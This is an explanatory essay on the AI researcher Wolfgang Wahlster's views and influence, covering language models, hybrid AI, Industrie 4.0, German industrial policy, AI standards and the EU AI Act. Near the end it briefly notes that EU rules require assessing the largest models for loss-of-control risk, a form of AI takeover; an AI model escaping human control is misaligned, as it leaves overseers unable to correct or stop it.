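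He described AI as a threat to taxi drivers' whole jobs but only to tasks done by lawyers and programmers. This is odd, because the same evening he rated AI below people at perceiving and moving and above them at some kinds of analysis, which would suggest that lawyers and programmers are in more danger than taxi drivers.

AI has advanced well beyond his forecast for programming. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He had in mind a neural network that replaces a hand-written program, such as one for analysing medical images, but today's models can also write ordinary code, which programmers can read, test and correct. This helps keep people in control, as he wants, provided that they still find time to read the code.

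### What he has said about language models

In *Understanding computational dialogue understanding*, a paper for a Royal Society journal, Wahlster (2023) asked whether large language models are "super-parrots or a milestone" on the way to human-like understanding of dialogue. He used ChatGPT to show some limits of the approach and suggested that systems might improve by learning interactively from human trainers.

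He also drew lessons from forty years of building dialogue systems. One was "no presentation without representation", which means that a system should keep an explicit internal record of whatever it presents to the user, so that it can answer follow-up questions such as "What do you mean by the second one?" Another was the "anticipation feedback loop", in which a system works out how the user is likely to understand a sentence before presenting it, and rephrases it if necessary. Language models can often answer follow-up questions and anticipate how users will understand a sentence without a separate component for either task, though less predictably than Wahlster would like.

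Wahlster listed obeying the maxims of conversation among the great challenges that remained. These come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. Chatbots break the maxim of truthfulness when they "hallucinate", or invent plausible facts. Drechsler warned Wenke in August 2026 about recommendations of books and references to papers that do not exist. The researcher André Meyer-Vitali is more dismissive than Wahlster. He says in DFKI's *Trusted AI* that deep learning, the technique behind these models, gives them no true understanding of a problem.

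However, a neural network may be able to develop on its own some of the structure that hybrid AI is supposed to add. In the same journal issue as Wahlster's paper, Ellie Pavlick considered the objection that language models lack the structured symbols many scientists think human thought depends on. According to Bundy and colleagues, she judged the objection "not proven" because the models' internal representations may turn out to have a symbolic character.

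In October 2026 Wahlster presented a video on the history, strengths and future of German AI research. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2026), a German science news service, announced it as an overview of the main lines of development and did not mention language models.

### Does AI still need explicit rules?

Statistical learning has gone much further than Wahlster expected in 2017. Language models have acquired much of the knowledge he thought statistical learning could hardly reach, and a single model can translate, write programs and discuss Maxwell's equations. In a way, they return to the goal of his first phase, one method for many problems, using the techniques of the third. They also don't meet his standard for training data, since they learn from too much text for anyone to remove every error and prejudice.

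His colleagues at DFKI have adjusted the case for hybrid AI accordingly. Daniel Sonntag told Müller at a conference in Bremen in 2026 that learned models can do far more than they could ten years ago and will keep getting better at reasoning, but he maintained that "tasks that need explicit constraints and guarantees will still require symbolic methods". He wants a division of labour in which the model can draw on explicit expert knowledge while it works. Andreas Hotho, a data scientist in Würzburg, told Müller in *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle* that hybrid AI is new rather than a return to the old rule-based systems.

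The best evidence for this position comes from mathematics. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with learning by trial and error, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. By 2026 AI developers were also pairing language models with proof checkers in research mathematics. Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, not rules learned from data, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A language model can therefore try out bold ideas, and Lean will catch its mistakes as long as the theorem has been stated correctly.

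This is a hybrid system in Wahlster's broad sense. He said knowledge-based systems ran into trouble because people had to write down all the knowledge by hand. AI can now do some of that writing, which he did not anticipate in his history. To give AlphaProof enough practice, Google DeepMind had another language model translate ordinary maths problems into Lean's language. For the Olympiad itself, people still translated the problems by hand.

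Still, the proofs meet only half of Wahlster's demands. Lean can guarantee that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Mathematics is also unusual in having an exact definition of a correct answer. Nobody can write such a definition for a good medical treatment, so a checker would have no standard to apply. The "weak AI" that Sonntag defends would, for example, recognise malignant tissue in an image, and experts would correct its results where necessary. Those experts will need explanations they can test, especially once the system is usually better than they are.

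## What AI policy has he sought for Germany and Europe?

Wahlster wants Germany to put AI into its factories, machines and business software, because the country already exports them. He has asked for public money for applied research, early technical standards, and strict rules only for dangerous uses. He pursued most of this through advisory bodies that help write government programmes. Their best-known product is Industrie 4.0, the German programme for factories whose machines and products are networked and partly control themselves.

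### Who invented Industrie 4.0?

Wahlster introduced the idea in an article of 1 April 2011, written with Henning Kagermann and Wolf-Dieter Lukas. Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, was at acatech, the German academy of engineering, and Lukas was a senior official in the research ministry. Two days later, Wahlster used the term in a speech to some 3,000 executives at the opening of the Hanover trade fair. Chancellor Angela Merkel picked it up in her own remarks straight afterwards.

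The plan was originally about "cyber-physical production systems", meaning factory equipment and products with built-in sensors, computing and network connections. In DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), Wahlster recalls that all three men found this name too unwieldy. At a meeting in Berlin in December 2010, he suggested "Industrie 4.0", which hints at a fourth industrial revolution and at software version numbers.

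Wahlster went further in his 2017 Mainz speech, saying that he himself had proclaimed the fourth industrial revolution under this name. acatech's *The fourth industrial revolution and „Industry 5.0″* attributes the term to all three men, and Kagermann and Wahlster (2022), in *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, call it "our term". Wahlster may well have suggested the name, though the detailed account of that meeting is his own. Other people also contributed to the underlying ideas. An acatech study led by Manfred Broy had already identified many uses for cyber-physical systems, and the three men's contribution was to pick manufacturing.

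### One pill case on its way through the factory

On a traditional production line, a central program fixes the sequence of steps, and every item gets the same treatment. Wahlster's research group tried attaching the instructions to each item instead. He calls the result a semantic product memory, a digital diary that stays with the object and that software from different companies can interpret.

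Seissler, Heck and colleagues (2010), in *Bridging the Gap between Digital Object Memory Information and Its Binary Representation*, describe a working example from the 2010 Hanover fair, a year before the slogan. The product was a case of dietary supplements with an individual mixture of three kinds of pill:

1. A radio tag on the empty case stores the order, including the number of pills of type A.
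2. At the filling station, a reader copies the tag's contents into the memory of the machine's controller. To the controller, this is only a string of ones and zeros.
3. The controller asks a server where in the string the number for type A is. The server looks it up in a table and sends back the position. The number takes up eight bits, which is enough for any value from 0 to 255.
4. The station drops in the right number of pills, and the case gets its cap. The system then writes the weight to the tag, where later stations can use it to check the quality.

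The tag only stores numbers, and the controller makes the decisions, but the next case on the belt can hold a different mixture without anyone changing the program. When engineers rearranged the data on the tag, they had to edit only the table on the server. In a real plant, changing the controller's code means a costly new approval. The demonstration ran for five days without a fault.

In Wahlster's full vision, machines compete for work in a market. He told the automation company Festo that machines would carry web servers the size of a sugar lump and offer their services to the workpieces. Each workpiece would go to whichever machine could do the next step fastest and most cheaply, and store the choice in its memory. If one capping station can start now for three cents and another in two minutes for two cents, software acting for an urgent order picks the first, based on a value per minute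 that someone has set beforehand. If that station breaks down, it stops making offers and the workpieces go to the other one, so nobody has to rewrite the schedule.

A product's diary can continue after it leaves the factory. In *SemProM*, Wahlster (2013) imagines a box of chocolates whose memory shows that someone squeezed it too hard during loading, so the shop sends it back. A company that keeps a product under its own control can use any data format it likes, but here the factory, the haulier and the shop must all be able to interpret the same record, so they need a common format. This is one reason Wahlster takes such an interest in standards.

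### How the idea reached the government

Wahlster helped create the demand for this research and also carried it out. He coined the term "digital product memory" in 2007 and chaired the committee that used it in drafting the research ministry's ICT 2020 funding programme. The programme recommended a group of projects on digital product memory. The first was SemProM, which he led scientifically and for which the ministry paid €16.46 million between 2008 and 2011. He reports all this openly, and the project led to nine patent applications and three new companies. But it is uncomfortable for an adviser to help choose a research theme and then run the first project, especially at an institute that depends on project grants.

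Industrie 4.0 took a similar route. From 2006 to 2013 Wahlster belonged to the Forschungsunion, a panel of business people and scientists that advised the government on its high-tech strategy. Annette Schavan, then research minister, asked him, Kagermann and Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post for ambitious projects that would put German research to practical use in industry. In January 2011 the panel adopted their project, Industrie 4.0, which aimed to make Germany the leading supplier of cyber-physical systems by 2020. The three then published the working group's final report, *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0* (Arbeitskreis Industrie 4.0, 2013), which Merkel received at the Hanover fair that April.

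In 2017 the research ministry founded Plattform Lernende Systeme, partly at acatech's suggestion. During the pandemic, its steering committee, which included Wahlster, issued a position paper calling for AI that can be certified, better infrastructure for sharing data, and more training (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2020).

These bodies gave German policy unusual continuity and brought in the trade unions early, but they also left much of the assessment to the founders. When the European Commission began to promote an "Industry 5.0", the German bodies objected, and Wahlster defended the name Industrie 4.0 in a July 2024 interview, DFKI's *3 questions to Wolfgang Wahlster*. He considered it an advantage that the term is elastic and now covers things that did not exist in 2010, such as production planning with generative AI. That elasticity makes it hard to judge whether the programme has succeeded,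 since any later advance can count as part of it. He also conceded in the interview that complexity and a lack of specialists still keep many companies, particularly smaller ones, from introducing Industrie 4.0.

### Give up on shopping, keep the factories

Wahlster set out his industrial strategy in the joint interview with Tanja Rückert of Bosch. The interview dates from late 2020 or 2021, since he refers to a finished standards plan that came out on 30 November 2020. He said it was no longer worth investing heavily in AI for consumer platforms such as online shops, because Germany could not catch up with Amazon or Alibaba worldwide. He wanted Germany to concentrate on what he saw as its strengths: industrial AI, business software and robots that work alongside people.

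He thought that Germany was spending enough on AI research by international standards. The government had adopted a national AI strategy in 2018 with €3 billion and raised the sum to €5 billion in 2020. But he thought the state lacked courage in procurement. He suggested that it could award a contract, for instance in urban transport, to the most innovative bidder rather than the cheapest. He said that agencies in the United States and China already did this and that AI start-ups often won.

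This is one of his better proposals. A young company often needs a first big customer more than another grant, and European procurement law already allows authorities to weigh quality against price. But officials would have to judge which offer is most innovative, which is harder to check than which is cheapest. They would need technical expertise and permission to be wrong now and then.

His opinion of the research budget has held up less well. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, a 2025 collection of expert views, Marius Lindauer of Hanover says that Germany invests less in AI research and infrastructure than the United States and China, and is too afraid of risk. By then OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and the European Union had responded with a €200 billion investment initiative.

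### Was Germany two or three years ahead?

In the interview with Rückert, Wahlster said that Germany led the world in industrial AI and was two to three years ahead of China and the United States. In the DFKI interview of 2021, he said German suppliers of factory components had "a lead of one or two years". By 2024 he still saw a global lead but no longer gave a figure. Nobody seems to have measured such a lead independently, and it is unclear how anyone would.

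The available evidence partly supports his claim. German companies were strong in factory equipment, and SAP was a world leader in business software. But the International Federation of Robotics counted 371 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Germany in 2020, well behind South Korea (932), though ahead of China (246). China also overtook Germany as the largest exporter of machinery that year, according to VDMA, the German engineering association. The claim looks weakest for collaborative robots. The market leader, Universal Robots, was a Danish company with an American owner, and Kuka, the best-known German robot maker, belonged to the Chinese group Midea.

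Since then the balance has moved further towards China. In 2023 China had 470 robots per 10,000 employees and Germany had 429. Robot density measures how many robots factories use, not how capable they are, so it cannot refute a claim about AI. It does make a lasting lead over China less likely, because highly automated factories also produce the data that industrial AI learns from. The European Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025) describes the development and use of AI across the EU as still limited, despite its strong industrial base.

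### Can Europe do without its own large models?

Large language models have blurred Wahlster's division between consumer and industrial AI, which made sense when shopping recommendations and welding robots ran on unrelated software. In 2024 he said that the newest collaborative robots write part of their own code with the help of large language and action models. Some of the internet companies to which he had been ready to leave the consumer market are among those with the most money and computing power for such models, so a German robot maker may depend on them for a central component.

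According to a discussion paper hosted by EFI, the German government's expert commission on research and innovation, Germany's basic decision is whether to develop industrial markets or make a big push for foundation models, the large general models on which other applications build. Limited computing power is a serious obstacle to the second option. The economist Monika Schnitzer told FAZ (2026) that Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing capacity but 20 percent of its economic output. She wants more European capacity, partly for applications that affect security.

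Wahlster's own standard for sovereignty is lower. In 2022, he and Kagermann defined it as self-determination, above all the freedom to choose one's technology, business partners and data storage location. They supported Gaia-X, a European project for exchanging data under common rules, and hoped for software that could move between competing cloud services without changes. A company that can switch suppliers does not need to own the model. This works as long as there is another good supplier, and for the most capable models the choice is small and mostly American or Chinese.

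German researchers have built Teuken-7B, a language model for the EU's official languages, in a project that included DFKI. It has seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Kristian Kersting, who works in Darmstadt and at DFKI, argues in the 2025 collection that Europe should not join the race to build ever larger models. Like Wahlster, he recommends hybrid AI, partly because it can be more efficient. This approach could be useful in factories, where a specialised system is often enough, but it would not give Europe a substitute for a general model that writes software or does research.

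### Standards as industrial policy

The standards plan that Wahlster mentioned to Rückert was the German Standardization Roadmap on AI. The national AI strategy had called for standards, and DIN, Germany's standards institute, started work on the roadmap with the electrical engineering body DKE and the economics ministry. At the launch, Wahlster told DIN (2019) that the roadmap would list existing standards and rank the missing ones by urgency, particularly for quality, explainability and reliability. He chaired the steering group, and about 300 experts worked on the roadmap.

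The first edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), recommended a basic security standard for all AI systems and a practical first test of how much harm a system could do. It also proposed a national programme to develop reliable tests and make certification meaningful. It listed 83 needs for action, 11 of them for legislators. The second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the work to fields such as finance and energy and again gave priority to testing and certification. Several standards projects followed, including one on explainability and another on how learning systems should report their uncertainty.

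Wahlster gave Rückert's interviewer two reasons for this effort. One was that manufacturers want certificates so that nobody can take them to court over faulty systems. That serves manufacturers, but it is a poor reason from the public's point of view, since a certified system can still injure someone. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, and a certificate alone does not release the manufacturer from liability.

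His other reason was market power: "Whoever sets the standards in this field later dominates the market." A company that helps write a standard can build its products to fit while competitors still have to adapt theirs. Europe's GSM standard for mobile phones helped Nokia and Ericsson in the 1990s, but it did not protect Nokia's phones from Apple and Google, which won with better software. In AI, market power has often created the standard. Many developers copied the interface through which programs call OpenAI's models because OpenAI already had the customers.

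The idea remains popular in Berlin. In her foreword to the *Abschlussbericht* of the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a government commission on competition and AI, Economics Minister Katherina Reiche presents a choice between watching others set the standards and helping to write the rules.

Standards may matter more for access to the European market than for dominance. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, a company that follows the official European standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. This helps small companies most, because they cannot afford lawyers to work out what "appropriate accuracy" means. But the standards were late, which became one of the main arguments for postponing parts of the law.

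### The risk pyramid and the AI Act

Wahlster wants the rules to depend on what people use AI for. In the interview with Rückert he described a risk pyramid with forbidden uses at the top and harmless ones at the bottom. He did not invent it. The German government's Data Ethics Commission had published a pyramid with five levels in 2019. His version is mainly interesting for its examples, which the AI Act treats rather differently:

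| Use | Wahlster | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends recipes | No regulation if possible, and no certificate | No certificate, but users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine |
| Stimulating a brain to make someone act against their will, outside medicine | Forbidden | Probably forbidden as manipulation, if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Weapons that select their own victims | Unethical | Outside the law |

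Wahlster also listed brain-to-brain communication among the forbidden uses, but the Act does not ban it. The most striking difference concerns weapons. The Act excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, because member states kept control of those matters, so it cannot ban one of the worst uses Wahlster could think of. An international treaty could, but governments have been discussing such weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on one.

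The Act has a large class of "high-risk" systems between the top and bottom levels, for example in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, defends this approach in the 2025 collection. The categories depend on the field of use, so they still apply when the technology changes, and the Commission can add new ones. This is close to Wahlster's thinking, although he did not specify the middle of his pyramid.

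The law also regulates general-purpose models, regardless of how they are used. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Tougher duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

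The recipe chatbot shows why ranking AI by use is not enough. In 2020 it would have been a small program that handled recipes. Today it may be built on a model that can also write software and find security holes. A regulator who looked only at the harmless recipes would miss the risks of that model. Companies that sign a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 must assess the largest models for risks that include loss of control, a version of the AI takeover that Wahlster calls science fiction.

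The Act applies in stages, and its timetable has been disputed. Its bans took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities because the governing coalition had collapsed. A draft law from September 2025 gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already oversees telecommunications and energy networks.

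### Too little regulation, or too much?

Wahlster supported some AI regulation, including certificates for risky products and red lines based on human dignity and self-determination. But he warned that rules for harmless applications would be excessive and obstruct innovation.

He still seems to underrate what regulation has to do. His pyramid depends on knowing what a product is for, which the developer of a general model cannot fully know. Certification also works better for a machine that stays the same after testing than for a model that its maker updates every few weeks. He relied heavily on industry's interest in standards. Janal observes that international technology companies have frequently ignored European rules on data protection and competition, so she asks for effective enforcement as well as a stronger European AI industry.

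Complaints that Europe regulates too much are strongest in the industries Wahlster cares about. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy paper based on interviews, finds that the AI Act overlaps with EU rules on machinery, medical devices and financial services. Small companies often cannot tell which rules apply or how to prove they comply with all of them. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier Aumovio says in the 2025 collection that the Act's paperwork adds to existing duties and could make products more expensive. Cars take so long to develop that the AI in them might be obsolete before production begins. She also sees a benefit, because a supplier that can prove its AI is safe will win customers more easily.

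American and Chinese developers must follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe, so it does not put European companies at a disadvantage there. It also spares everyone 27 different national laws. But a factory robot already has to meet the safety rules for machinery, and a second set of documents will rarely make it safer. The new rules add most for the general-purpose model that writes the robot's code, because no comparable safety law covered it before the Act.
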